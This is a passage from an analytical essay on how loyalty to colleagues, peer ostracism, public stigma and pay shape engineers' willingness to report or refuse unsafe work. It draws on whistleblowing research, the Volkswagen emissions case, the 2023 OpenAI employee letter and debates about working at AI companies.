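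The last study came closest to real reporting. In it, 157 people on an online jobs site wrote about fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous worker. The experimenters asked them whether to bar him from future jobs and whether he had broken the rules. Their answers averaged 4.36 after the fairness essay and a more lenient 3.72 after the loyalty essay. Loyalty had hardly protected strangers in the earlier experiments. It may have protected this one because the essay had just encouraged people to think of him as one of their own.

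Nobody in these experiments risked a friendship by reporting. But if a few sentences about loyalty can move people's answers by half a point, a company that constantly talks about team spirit might have a larger or at least more lasting effect, though nobody has shown this for engineers.

### What federal employees did

A 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees provides better evidence about real decisions. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed the answers of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Of these, 1,764 had told someone with the authority to act, such as a supervisor or an inspector, and 1,312 had told nobody. It excluded another 601 who had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or someone they did not specify.

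The study compared 14 possible influences on reporting at once. Concern for others (caring about society and public service) had the strongest link with reporting. Each extra point on its five-point scale raised the odds of reporting by about 32 per cent, while each extra point on the four-point scale for concern about loyalty lowered them by about 12 per cent. If someone with the lowest possible score on a scale had an even chance of reporting, moving to the top of the loyalty scale would lower that chance to about 41 per cent, and moving to the top of the concern-for-others scale would raise it to about 75 per cent.

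Loyalty seems to have mattered less than concern for others, and the estimate of its effect is fragile. The effect was only marginally significant once the psychologists took account of how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Loyalty was also more strongly linked to whether people said they would report hypothetical wrongdoing than to whether they had reported actual wrongdoing.

The loyalty scale combines worries about getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation, damaging relationships with co-workers and seeming disloyal. The first is close to guilt and the last is fear of disapproval, so the survey cannot show which of the two kept people quiet.

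People may also have adjusted their stated values to fit what they had done. To reduce this problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 other workers about their values before mentioning reporting. In this group, only loyalty and concern for others significantly predicted whether people said they would report. The workers expected fear of reprisals and protection from them to matter most, and ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh out of 14 influences. A manager who asks staff why people don't speak up may therefore hear much more about reprisals than about friendship.

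Most of the wrongdoing in the federal survey was waste, and only about 4 per cent involved danger to public health or safety. Colleagues might be more forgiving of someone who reports a danger to life, or less forgiving if the report halts their project.

Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, used the same survey to find out whether loyalty depends on who did wrong. As employees' agreement that their work unit had "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" rose from lowest to highest, their predicted chance of reporting a member of the unit fell from 61 to 48 per cent, while their chance of reporting someone outside it rose from 42 to 59 per cent. They suggest that people in close teams protect each other but feel safer reporting outsiders because they expect their teammates to support them.

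To test whether reporting had itself soured relations in some teams, the researchers excluded everyone whose report had met with hostility or other reactions from colleagues and managers. The pattern remained, and it also appeared among people who had reported anonymously.

This suggests a reason to employ safety inspectors from outside the team whose work they check. An inspector who belongs to a close-knit team of inspectors has colleagues who will support her when she reports a fault. If she sits with the designers, eats with them and depends on them for her next assignment, she may come to treat the fault as something to keep within the group. But an inspector who keeps her distance may learn less about the designers' work.

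### Groups that shut out people who report

Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people who took part in questionable conduct often treat those who speak out against it with contempt. More worryingly for an engineer who speaks out, honest colleagues may avoid her too.

In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2013) tested this in a game with 192 students. In each round, every player in a group of three drew a random income of up to 300 points and could claim to have drawn more. The others in the group saw the true income. Any of them could report the group, for no reward, and each liar then lost three times the amount by which he had exaggerated. If someone with a true income of 100 claimed 300, he ended the round with 300 points if nobody reported the group and minus 300 if somebody did. Lying therefore raised a player's expected score only if the chance of a report was below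 one in three.

Every three rounds, one member left each full group and had to join a group again to keep earning. In one version, the computer placed these players at random. In the other, a player could join only if every member of the group accepted her, and the members could see whether she had reported anyone, whether she had paid a penalty for lying, and how much she had claimed on average.

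When groups could not choose new members, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable in the average group. When groups could choose, they generally rejected people who had reported lies, even if nobody in the group was lying. Liars were more likely to get back into a group. Reporting became rarer, lying became more common, and some groups emerged where people lied and nobody reported it.

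Dishonest groups had a financial reason to reject reporters. Two liars could claim 225 points each per round, while three honest players could expect an average of 150 each. But an honest pair could expect only about 112 each, so they lost money by rejecting an honest newcomer if they could not find anyone else. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that even people who dislike lying may not want a reporter around, because they know a large enough gain could tempt them to lie.

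The players were strangers and the lies hurt nobody, so their dislike of people who reported lies did not depend on old friendships or on any damage to the group's work. Colleagues with stronger loyalties could reject such a person more harshly, but they might also respect reporting more if the lie endangered the public. In an engineering firm, project leaders often choose their own teams. A leader who hears that an engineer reported her last project may pick somebody else without thinking of this as a punishment, and the engineer may never learn why. Laws against retaliation are hard to apply to such decisions.

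### Wrongdoing for the firm's benefit

Loyalty can also lead people to do wrong themselves. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell (2010) studied unethical acts that employees intend to benefit their employer, such as exaggerating what a product can do or hiding damaging information from the public. They called this unethical pro-organisational behaviour. The earlier research on guilt-prone employees did not cover such acts.

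In two surveys of employees, Umphress and her colleagues measured how strongly people identified with their organisation and how strongly they believed in returning favours. According to Hildreth and colleagues' summary, people who identified with the organisation acted unethically only if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

Returning favours is usually a virtue. Suppose a company kept an engineer on full pay through a long illness, and a year later she finds a bad test result that would delay its main product. She may feel that she owes the company her help, and that hiding the result is a way to give it. Generous treatment could make some employees more willing to hide a danger, although it might also make others more willing to warn the company. The surveys relied on self-reports, and people may hide information more or less often than they say.

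Hildreth and colleagues found that loyalty can reduce cheating. In their first experiments, people they had prompted to think about loyalty cheated less than others. Students who were more loyal to their fraternities or study groups also cheated less than other members. But when competition was high, loyalty led to more cheating. The researchers propose that thinking about loyalty also brings honesty and other virtues to mind, and that people act on these unless cheating would clearly help the group, as it would when the group is competing against rivals.

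One reason for caution about these findings is that between 2021 and 2023 journals retracted four other articles that Francesca Gino had co-written, over evidence of data tampering. Max Bazerman co-wrote one of them. Gino denies falsifying data. Faults in those articles do not show that the results of *Blind loyalty?* are false, but its claim that loyalty makes people more honest needs confirmation by researchers unconnected with the original work. The federal survey supports only the weaker point that close ties at work sometimes increase reporting.

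### Whether a firm can deserve loyalty

An engineer might feel less guilty about reporting a danger if she decided that she owed her employer no loyalty. The philosopher Ronald Duska defended this view in *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty*, first published in the 1980s. He argued that loyalty belongs in relationships where people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a reward. A company, in his view, exists to make money and employs people for that purpose. It will usually dismiss them when they no longer serve it, and they may leave for better pay. Calling the company a family or a team encourages employees to make sacrifices that the company would not make for them. If Duska is right, an engineer who reports a danger betrays nobody and needs no special excuse.

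The argument does not settle what she owes her colleagues. Her teammate may have covered for her when her child was ill, and he may lose his job because of her report. Duska's conclusion gives her a reason to stop feeling guilty towards the company but not towards him, and the experiments suggest that loyalty to people is harder to overcome than loyalty to an organisation.

Robert Larmer (1992) took a different view in an article of the same title, calling whistleblowing "entirely compatible with employee loyalty" (quoted by Waytz and colleagues). Loyalty to someone means caring about what is good for them, which may differ from what they want. On this view, an engineer who reports a faulty valve before it kills someone may be helping her employer. Bergemann and Aven point out that most research on whistleblowing also treats it as an attempt to help the organisation, and most people who report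 do so internally first.

This is convincing when the report leads to a repair, but less so when it bankrupts the company. The reply that no company is better off making dangerous products relies on a moral definition of the company's interests, which employees who lose their jobs may not accept. An engineer might also persuade herself that she is acting out of loyalty without persuading her colleagues, which would reduce her guilt but not their disapproval.

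Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) found some support for this in three studies with a total of 929 participants. Thinking about a dilemma in more abstract terms made people more likely to report wrongdoing, particularly when loyalty was on their minds. The people a report would harm are usually close at hand, while those it would help are a larger and less clearly defined group, so feeling loyal to them takes some abstraction. An engineer may find this easier in a safety review than when sitting opposite the colleague whose design is faulty.

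### How loyalty can strengthen objections

Loyalty can also keep a concerned employee in the organisation long enough to change it, as the economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or object from within ("voice"). Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. The organisation then loses the people most likely to object, and its decline may continue with less resistance.

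A loyal engineer does not leave at the first disappointment, so she has more time to object and more reason to try. But Hirschman thought that objecting is most effective when people can credibly threaten to leave if it fails. A company can ignore an engineer without losing her if she will stay whatever happens. Loyalty therefore helps most when it makes engineers slower to leave but still willing to.

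This kind of loyalty conflicts with the loyalty norm. Suppose an engineer values fixing a fault at 10 and thinks an objection has a 30 per cent chance of success, so objecting is worth 3 to her. If she puts the awkwardness with colleagues at 1, she objects. If the team treats any complaint as a betrayal, she may put it at 4 and keep quiet. Her attachment to the team may then keep her in the job and also stop her from speaking. She would do more good by leaving, at least if she gave her reasons.

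How the organisation treats people also affects where they take their objections. In the federal survey, about four in five of those who reported wrongdoing went only to supervisors, higher officials or their agency's own inspector. Dungan and colleagues found that employees were more likely to stay within these channels if they thought their organisation was fair, or if it had taught them about their rights. Neither loyalty nor concern for others was significantly linked to whether people kept their reports inside these channels or went outside.

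Hirschman also considered organisations whose failures harm everyone, including former members. An official who disagrees with a war cannot escape its consequences by resigning, and the worse the war gets, the more he may feel he has to stay to prevent something worse. Hirschman thought American officials had delayed resigning over Vietnam for this reason. Colleagues can also weaken such a critic's influence by treating his dissent as a familiar role. President Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and because everyone knew what Moyers would say, they could easily hear him out and carry on.

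### Loyalty in AI companies

A safety researcher at an AI company may be in a similar position. Resigning would not protect her from the effects of a dangerous system, and she may believe the company would be less careful without her. If her colleagues expect her to object to every release, they may listen politely and release the system anyway.

An engineer may be loyal to a mission as well as to an employer. OpenAI began as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity, and Anthropic presents itself as a company devoted to AI safety. Duska's argument fits such organisations less well, because making money is not their only stated purpose. People may join them out of concern for the public and see their colleagues as allies in protecting it.

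This commitment could encourage an employee to report a danger, because hiding it would betray the mission. But if she believes that her company is more careful than its rivals, it could also keep her quiet, because a public report may seem to help the careless ones. Concern for the public and loyalty to the team then both give her reason to stay quiet, and she may find it hard to tell them apart. It might help to ask whether she would want a rival's employee to report the same danger. If she would, her silence has more to do with who the report would hurt than with how dangerous the system is.

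Close social circles make it harder to speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes the AI industry as relatively tight-knit. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared San Francisco to a college town for AI researchers, a small circle of people who see each other at work and at weekends. An engineer who leaves her job in such a circle may meet the same people at her next company and at her friends' parties, so she may not get away from her colleagues' disapproval as she could in many other industries.

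Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. The risk of losing social standing was a deterrent in 14 cases and not in 7, with too little evidence to judge the other 9. Expected harm to the organisation was a deterrent in only 2. These people seem to have worried much more about what others would think than about damaging their employer. But the sample includes only people who eventually reported, so it leaves out anyone who stayed silent out of loyalty to an employer. Loyalty of that kind may be more common than these figures suggest.

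Shares in the company increase both an employee's private gain from going along, B, and her loss from breaking ranks, L. If her report lowers the share price, she loses money, and so do her friends who hold shares. Suppose she knows 50 colleagues who each hold $1 million in shares. A report that lowers the price by 10 per cent would cost them $5 million in total. Even if she owned no shares, she would know which colleagues had to delay buying a house because of her report.

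### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Three days later, hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days of the dismissal, the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the board was leaving.

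In Hirschman's terms, the employees used voice and backed it with a threat of exit. The threat worked because so many employees made it together and could work elsewhere. An AI company is worth little without the people who build its systems, so its staff can have considerable power over a board if they act as a group.

Their motives are much less clear. The letter accused the board of undermining the company's mission and of lacking competence, judgement and care for its employees. Many who signed may have believed this. Others may have been loyal to Altman personally, or wanted to keep their team together. The signatories also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. One person could have had all these motives at once.

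Disapproval from colleagues may also have led some employees to sign. Signing at first meant going against the board, but once most of the staff had signed, anyone who refused stood apart from her colleagues. Business Insider reported the following month that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and that few had really wanted to work at Microsoft. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, later said that staff had believed the company would collapse without him and that many were afraid to oppose him. She was a party to the dispute, but her account is consistent with what was public.

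The letter does not prove that OpenAI's staff cared more about money than safety, although some observers took it as proof. The board had not told staff of any specific danger, so they were not choosing between protecting their shares and protecting the public from a known risk. An employee worried about safety could reasonably have thought that moving most of the company into Microsoft would make matters worse, and that reinstating Altman was the best way to prevent it. The letter also does not show that staff would act together to stop an unsafe release, because that would mean giving up income and delaying their colleagues' work, whereas restoring Altman protected both.

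Comparing those who signed the letter with those who did not would reveal little, because more than nine in ten signed. A secret ballot would have been more informative. If support had dropped sharply when nobody could see how anyone else voted, fear of colleagues' disapproval would have been a likely explanation. If support had stayed above 90 per cent, that fear would have mattered less, and loyalty, money and concern for the mission would all have remained possible reasons for signing.

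## Disapproval by outsiders, and who takes the job

Outsiders, unlike colleagues, usually do not know what an individual engineer has done, so Shavell expected them to blame the company rather than her. Peaceful protest counts as disapproval here, but threats and violence do not, because they are crimes and a person can fear them without caring what the attacker thinks of her.

### What outside disapproval requires

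McAdams and Rasmusen (2005) explain in *Norms in Law and Economics* that disapproval depends on what a person believes others think of her. An engineer can therefore win esteem by fooling people, and a more careful engineer gets no credit for precautions that nobody hears about.

Outsiders' disapproval can restrain an engineer only if they learn of the unsafe work, connect it with her, and condemn it. She must also care what they think and be unable to easily find friendlier people to spend time with.

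In the inequality from earlier sections, the first three conditions determine p, the chance of blame, and the last determines D, its weight. The engineer in a firm had a p of one in twenty. That figure could arise if outsiders have an even chance of learning about the unsafe work, a one in five chance of then finding out who did it, and an even chance of condemning her for it:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

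With a D of 4, expected blame is 0.2. If the firm had to publish the name of everyone who approved a design, the middle figure would become 1 and expected blame would rise to 1. Her job is worth 6 to her, so publishing names alone would not change her mind.

Firms can hide unsafe work with confidentiality agreements and trade secrets, and outsiders who do see a design may not understand it. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing software that detected when a diesel car was in an official emissions test and turned its pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The public did not learn of this until September 2015, after researchers had measured emissions from moving cars, so for nine years the engineers had little to fear from outsiders.

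Readers may learn little about individuals even from an insider's account of a company. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls being a junior employee at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023. He chose episodes that he thought respected the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, and changed details that could identify people.

An outsider can more easily find out where an engineer works than what she does there. Someone who meets her at a party may learn that she works for OpenAI, but not whether she relaxed a safety filter or spent a month arguing against the change. If he disapproves of her either way, his disapproval gives her a reason to leave the company or hide her job, but not to work more safely while she stays.

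Some employees hide where they work. Xataka's *En Silicon Valley hay trabajadores de las grandes tecnológicas*, relaying a report in Wired, describes Gary, a 23-year-old who joined the data company Palantir on a salary of $250,000. One date called him a devil, and another asked how he could live with himself. He now tells people he works in AI and doesn't name the company.

Outsiders may also condemn an engineer for something other than unsafe work. *美国年轻人恋爱新观* (2026), an article about dating in America by the Chinese popular science publisher 果壳, quotes a teacher who would think less of a man who worked at OpenAI because she objects to companies trying to replace human workers. An engineer could not overcome that objection by making a model less dangerous. She trusts Anthropic more because it often calls for attention to AI safety, but she can learn little from those calls about how carefully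 its engineers work.

The same article shows how easily an engineer can find more welcoming people. At a San Francisco dating event in October 2026, people booed when the host introduced two men who worked in AI. She had held the event in seven cities and had not seen such a strong reaction elsewhere. But the founder of a matchmaking service for Chinese people in North America said that some clients now ask specifically for AI engineers, preferably from OpenAI or Anthropic. These anecdotes do not show how common either attitude is.

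Some engineers may care more about their standing at work than about strangers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations.

### When the blame falls on the firm

Outsiders who cannot identify an engineer can still punish her employer by boycotting its products, refusing to work for it or criticising it in the press. Suppose a boycott costs a company with 5,000 employees $10 million. If the employees share the loss equally, each loses $2,000, whether she approved the dangerous product, objected to it or had nothing to do with it. The loss gives the company a reason to be careful, but it gives an individual engineer almost none unless the company finds out who was at fault and passes the penalty on.

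Trouble with recruiting can put more direct pressure on firms, because they depend on skilled people. Schneider, Brun and Weber give some examples, which they treat as anecdotal, in a footnote to *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024). Former recruiters said that Facebook struggled to attract the best candidates after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris have warned in their annual reports that their image makes recruitment harder.

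Bad press and political anger tend to reach the people at the top. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs in Congress have promised to investigate AI companies, and that one senator welcomed talk of televised trials for technology executives. The engineers who trained the models are harder for the public to identify than a chief executive, and they are unlikely to be called to testify.

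### How stigmatised workers protect each other

Some people cannot hide their work and face disapproval every day. Sociologists use the term "dirty work" for occupations that society regards as physically, socially or morally tainted. Research mostly suggests that people in such jobs do not think badly of themselves. In their 1999 article *How can you do it?*, Ashforth and Kreiner argue that the stigma helps to create a strong group culture, which protects its members.

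Members of such a group can reframe the work, as when a weapons engineer says that she defends her country. They can recalibrate, so that a small safety improvement seems large and the remaining danger seems small. They can refocus on parts of the job that carry no stigma, such as an interesting technical problem. They also compare themselves with people who make them look good, and give less weight to critics than to supporters. These methods resemble Bandura's moral disengagement, but here the group teaches them to its members.

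Managers help workers cope with disapproval from outsiders. For *Normalizing dirty work*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers in 18 stigmatised occupations. The managers described presenting the work favourably, surrounding their staff with supportive people, and confronting clients and members of the public who looked down on the work. They also described more defensive tactics.

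If an engineering firm reacts in the same way, public criticism could make its engineers less likely to refuse unsafe work. Suppose a campaign doubles the chance that outsiders blame an engineer, from 0.05 to 0.1, but her colleagues teach her to care half as much, so D falls from 4 to 2. Her expected blame stays at 0.2. If the criticism also draws the team closer and raises the penalty for breaking ranks from 3 to 4, she has more reason to go along with unsafe work than before.

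This reaction isn't inevitable. Kreiner and Ashforth's later paper, *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work*, considers workers who feel ambivalent about a stigmatised occupation or distance themselves from it, because they feel the pull of both their occupation and the wider society. Colleagues may find it harder to reassure an engineer who has close friends outside the industry. Engineers also have job alternatives that many people in stigmatised jobs lack, so those convinced by the criticism can leave.

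### Pay for work that people think immoral

If people avoid a job because they think it immoral, an employer may have to pay more to fill it. Adam Smith made this argument in 1776 about actors and opera singers, whose profession was then disreputable. He predicted that their pay would fall if public opinion of them improved, because more people would want the work.

Schneider and colleagues express the idea in a simple model. A worker accepts a job if

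w − e − θI ≥ u

where w is the wage, e is the effort the job takes, I is how immoral people think the job is, θ is how much this worker minds doing such work, and u is the value of her best alternative. If I rises, the employer must either raise w or make do with people who have a low θ. Usually it does both.

Suppose ten engineers can each earn $100,000 elsewhere, and a firm needs six of them. When the public thinks the firm's work is harmless, all ten are willing to work there for $100,000. If the public comes to see the work as immoral, the first engineer does not mind, the second wants an extra $1,000, the third $2,000, and so on up to $9,000 for the tenth. To hire six at the same wage, the firm must now pay $105,000. The four who mind most turn the job down, and the one who does not mind at all earns $5,000 more than she needed to accept it.

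Schneider and colleagues looked for this pattern in Swiss wages. They asked 177 students how moral or immoral it was to work in each of 20 industries, and compared the answers with the wages of 32,638 workers between 2010 and 2016. An increase of one standard deviation in an industry's perceived immorality was associated with 14.8 per cent higher hourly wages, after they adjusted for differences such as age, experience and industry size. Because they had picked those industries themselves, they repeated the comparison with 50 industries chosen by assistants who did not know the study's purpose. The difference was then 7.4 per cent using students' ratings and 9.1 per cent using ratings from a broader sample of the population.

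Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, found that firms and sectors with better environmental ratings pay less, even for the same occupation. Robert Frank reported in 1996 that employers with a reputation for social responsibility paid less. Early comparisons of pay at non-profit and commercial employers gave mixed results. None of these comparisons can rule out other differences between jobs as the cause. For example, banks and weapons manufacturers may pay well because they are profitable, or because the hours are long.

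### Who accepts the work

Experiments can remove these other differences. In Schneider and colleagues' first experiment, 240 participants in Zurich began with a game in which they could lie about a die roll to earn more money, at the expense of another person and of a donation to treat children with malaria. About 27 per cent lied for gain. The participants then competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client, who would choose one of ten options. Nine options earned the client money and paid for a child's treatment, while the tenth earned her nothing and took a treatment away. In some markets the job was to recommend one of the nine good options, and in others it was to recommend the bad one while claiming in writing that it would save the most children.

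Almost all participants applied for the honest job, but many refused to apply for the dishonest one at any wage. The dishonest job paid an average of 2.58 francs more than the honest job, which paid about 2.90 francs. Firms filled about 1.2 fewer jobs per round when the work was dishonest, so the refusals prevented some harm.

In that experiment, a participant who refused the harmful job could hope that nobody would do it. In the second experiment, with 354 people, refusing could not keep the job from being done, because there were always four such jobs and a computer took any that people left unfilled. The job was to spread a false statement playing down gun deaths among American children, and to move money from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. Anyone who took the job could pay 0.2 francs to move 0.4 francs instead of 0.6, but the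 computer never did this. Someone who cared only about reducing harm therefore had a reason to take the job.

| Experiment | Participants | Applied for the harmful job | Hired for it in an average round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lied for gain in the die game | 91% | 76% |
| First | Did not | 62% | 50% |
| Second | Lied for gain in the die game | 97% | 65% |
| Second | Did not | 79% | 44% |

Many of the more honest participants in the second experiment were not persuaded by the replacement argument. They stayed away even though the work would go ahead without them and they could have made it less harmful. One participant left the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. Like George, the unemployed chemist, these people apparently did not want to do the harmful work themselves.

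It is less clear that they feared disapproval. The other participants could see their photographs and which jobs they had taken, but were very unlikely to know them. The economists say that concern for their image and discomfort at doing wrong could both explain the refusals. An audience whose opinion mattered more to them might have produced a larger effect.

### Does condemnation leave a worse workforce?

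Disapproval may therefore drive away the engineers most likely to refuse unsafe work, and lead firms to pay the others more to stay. If a plant loses the three people who used to argue for extra tests, it may become more dangerous even though the public now condemns it more strongly. An engineer who is paid more also loses more if the firm dismisses her.

However, the experiments suggest that this selection effect may be modest. In the second experiment, 54 per cent of participants had lied for gain. If that share was the same in every market, the hiring rates in the table imply that they made up about 63 per cent of those hired for the harmful job. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs together, those who had lied paid for the better outcome 16 per cent of the time, and the others did so 40 per cent of the time. At these rates, the larger share of people who had lied would reduce how often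 those hired paid for the better outcome by only about 2 percentage points.

Schneider and colleagues also included a beneficial job, in which workers moved money towards gun safety and could pay the same 0.2 francs to move more. To the researchers' surprise, workers paid to improve the result 34 per cent of the time in the harmful job and 17 per cent of the time in the beneficial one, even though the harmful job attracted less honest people. Workers in the harmful job may have been able to afford it because they earned more, and they may also have wanted to make up for having taken the job. After the economists allowed for wages, the difference fell to about 10 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

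This is encouraging, but the improvement cost 0.2 francs and nobody could lose a job over it. An engineer who adds a cheap safeguard to a dangerous machine is in a similar position, whereas one who refuses to approve the machine may risk her whole salary. High pay could make engineers more likely to add the safeguard and less likely to refuse approval.

A company that successfully presents dangerous work as a moral mission may instead attract people who care a great deal about safety, and pay them less than it would otherwise have to. Vendrov says he decided to join Anthropic during a conversation with a co-founder who described serious people in Washington following AI closely. A recruiter then asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his shares, and said that all the co-founders had done so. To recruits like him, the job offered a chance to do good. Such recruits may or may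 not remain careful after they join.

### Making one person answerable

A government can require firms to decide in advance who is responsible for what, so that outsiders don't have to find out after a failure. A British parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were collective. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, requires each bank to record which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in that part, the regulators can penalise the manager, but they must show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had taken such steps.

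The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, evaluated it in 2020. Most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. However, firms may be reluctant to tell their regulator that its rules are useless, and changes to banks' pay and capital rules since the financial crisis may explain some of the improvement. The survey is better evidence that managers know their responsibilities than that they take fewer risks.

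The regulators have penalised few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. A later case is closer to engineering. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready.

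A similar rule in engineering would make outsiders more likely to blame the named manager and make her feel more responsible, but it might make everyone below her feel less responsible. An engineer who doubts that a valve is safe could tell herself that the manager's name is on the form. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments suggest that blame works best when it falls on the person who makes the choice, so the rule should name someone who understands the danger and has the power to stop the work. It should also require engineers to tell that person about their doubts.

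### The Volkswagen engineer who went to prison

Courts sometimes punish one engineer for a decision that many people shared. James Liang had worked for Volkswagen since 1983 and helped to develop the software that cheated emissions tests. He moved to the United States in 2008 to help launch the diesel cars there. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to help the prosecutors. His lawyer described him as a loyal employee who had not devised the scheme. In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, more than the prosecutors had asked for. The judge said he hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives.

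Prosecutors could identify Liang because, unlike customers and neighbours, they can demand documents and offer leniency in return for testimony. His case also shows engineers that a court may not accept orders or loyalty as an excuse.

Criminal punishment has weaknesses as a deterrent. American courts imprisoned only one other person, Oliver Schmidt, a manager arrested in Florida. Prosecutors charged several others who were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. An engineer who compared these outcomes might conclude that she could avoid an American prison by staying in Germany. A German court convicted four more former employees in 2025, almost twenty years after work on the software began. To be deterred in 2006, an engineer would have had to imagine a punishment that was both distant and unlikely.

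Volkswagen had also clearly broken the law. Prosecutors can do much less about an engineer who accepts a thin safety margin that no regulation forbids, and guilt also tends to be weakest in such cases.

### What the public thinks of AI companies

Most Americans disapprove of how companies are developing AI. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a September poll, 73 per cent said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a third poll, in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction.

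These questions concern the technology and the companies, so they do not show what people think of an individual engineer. Many respondents may blame the executives and feel no hostility towards the staff. Opinion about AI is also mixed. In the third poll, half the respondents said AI was good for them personally, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few wanted to stop it completely. An AI engineer can reasonably believe that many people who worry about AI also value what she makes.

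On 11 July 2026, about 400 protesters, including some who work in AI, marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). The organisers demanded that every chief executive promise to pause if the other leading companies did, and the crowd chanted against Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that protesters at a smaller march on 17 September asked employees of both companies to leave their jobs and push for international limits. AI researchers joined a protest at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, as Katsuyama (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

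Employees who walk past a protest know that the protesters condemn their employer. But the protesters cannot tell who is designing a more powerful AI model and who is testing whether it is safe, and once inside, employees can have lunch with colleagues who respect them. Protesters who used to work in the industry may be harder to dismiss than strangers, because they understand the work and may be friends of the employees.

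### Whether to condemn people who work there

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to condemn the staff of AI companies as well as the companies themselves. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could slow AI development by making it a less respectable career. The software engineer Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, puts the responsibility on ordinary engineers. He holds up Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, as an example of what most engineers never do. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, also praises Coxon and writes that people who leave have realised they were "useful idiots" for the companies and not the good guys.

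Others think careful people should take these jobs. A reply to the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* lists several reasons: to do well-funded safety research, influence colleagues and how the company uses its systems, learn about the latest technology, and be in a position to warn governments. The writer does not claim that these always outweigh the costs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his decision to leave a charitable funder, where he had spent years studying the dangers of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

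The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours took a middle position in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), answering "it's complicated" because so much depends on the role, the company and the person. Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, has since put more emphasis on what employees do after they join. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he wants them to object loudly when their company behaves badly, and sometimes to resign and speak in public. One of his examples is a draft law that he says Anthropic circulated privately. It would have let the American government halt the training of a dangerous model only through a single federal court, with orders that expired after 45 days.

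Part of this disagreement is about whether condemnation makes AI development slower or only less careful. Wiblin believes the companies fear losing staff and failing to recruit more. If he is right, and few people can do the work, a bad reputation could force a company to slow down or behave better. If replacements are easy to find, condemnation will mainly change who does the work, and the company may lose the people most willing to object. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI.

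Critics who condemn everyone at a company treat a safety researcher the same as a colleague who removes a safeguard, and give them both a reason to rely on each other for approval, as Ashforth and Kreiner would predict. Defenders of safety work reply that the two deserve different treatment. But a company can use the researcher's good name to recruit the colleague, and safety research can make it easier to release a more powerful system. A critic who accepts this may object to both jobs and still think one is worse.

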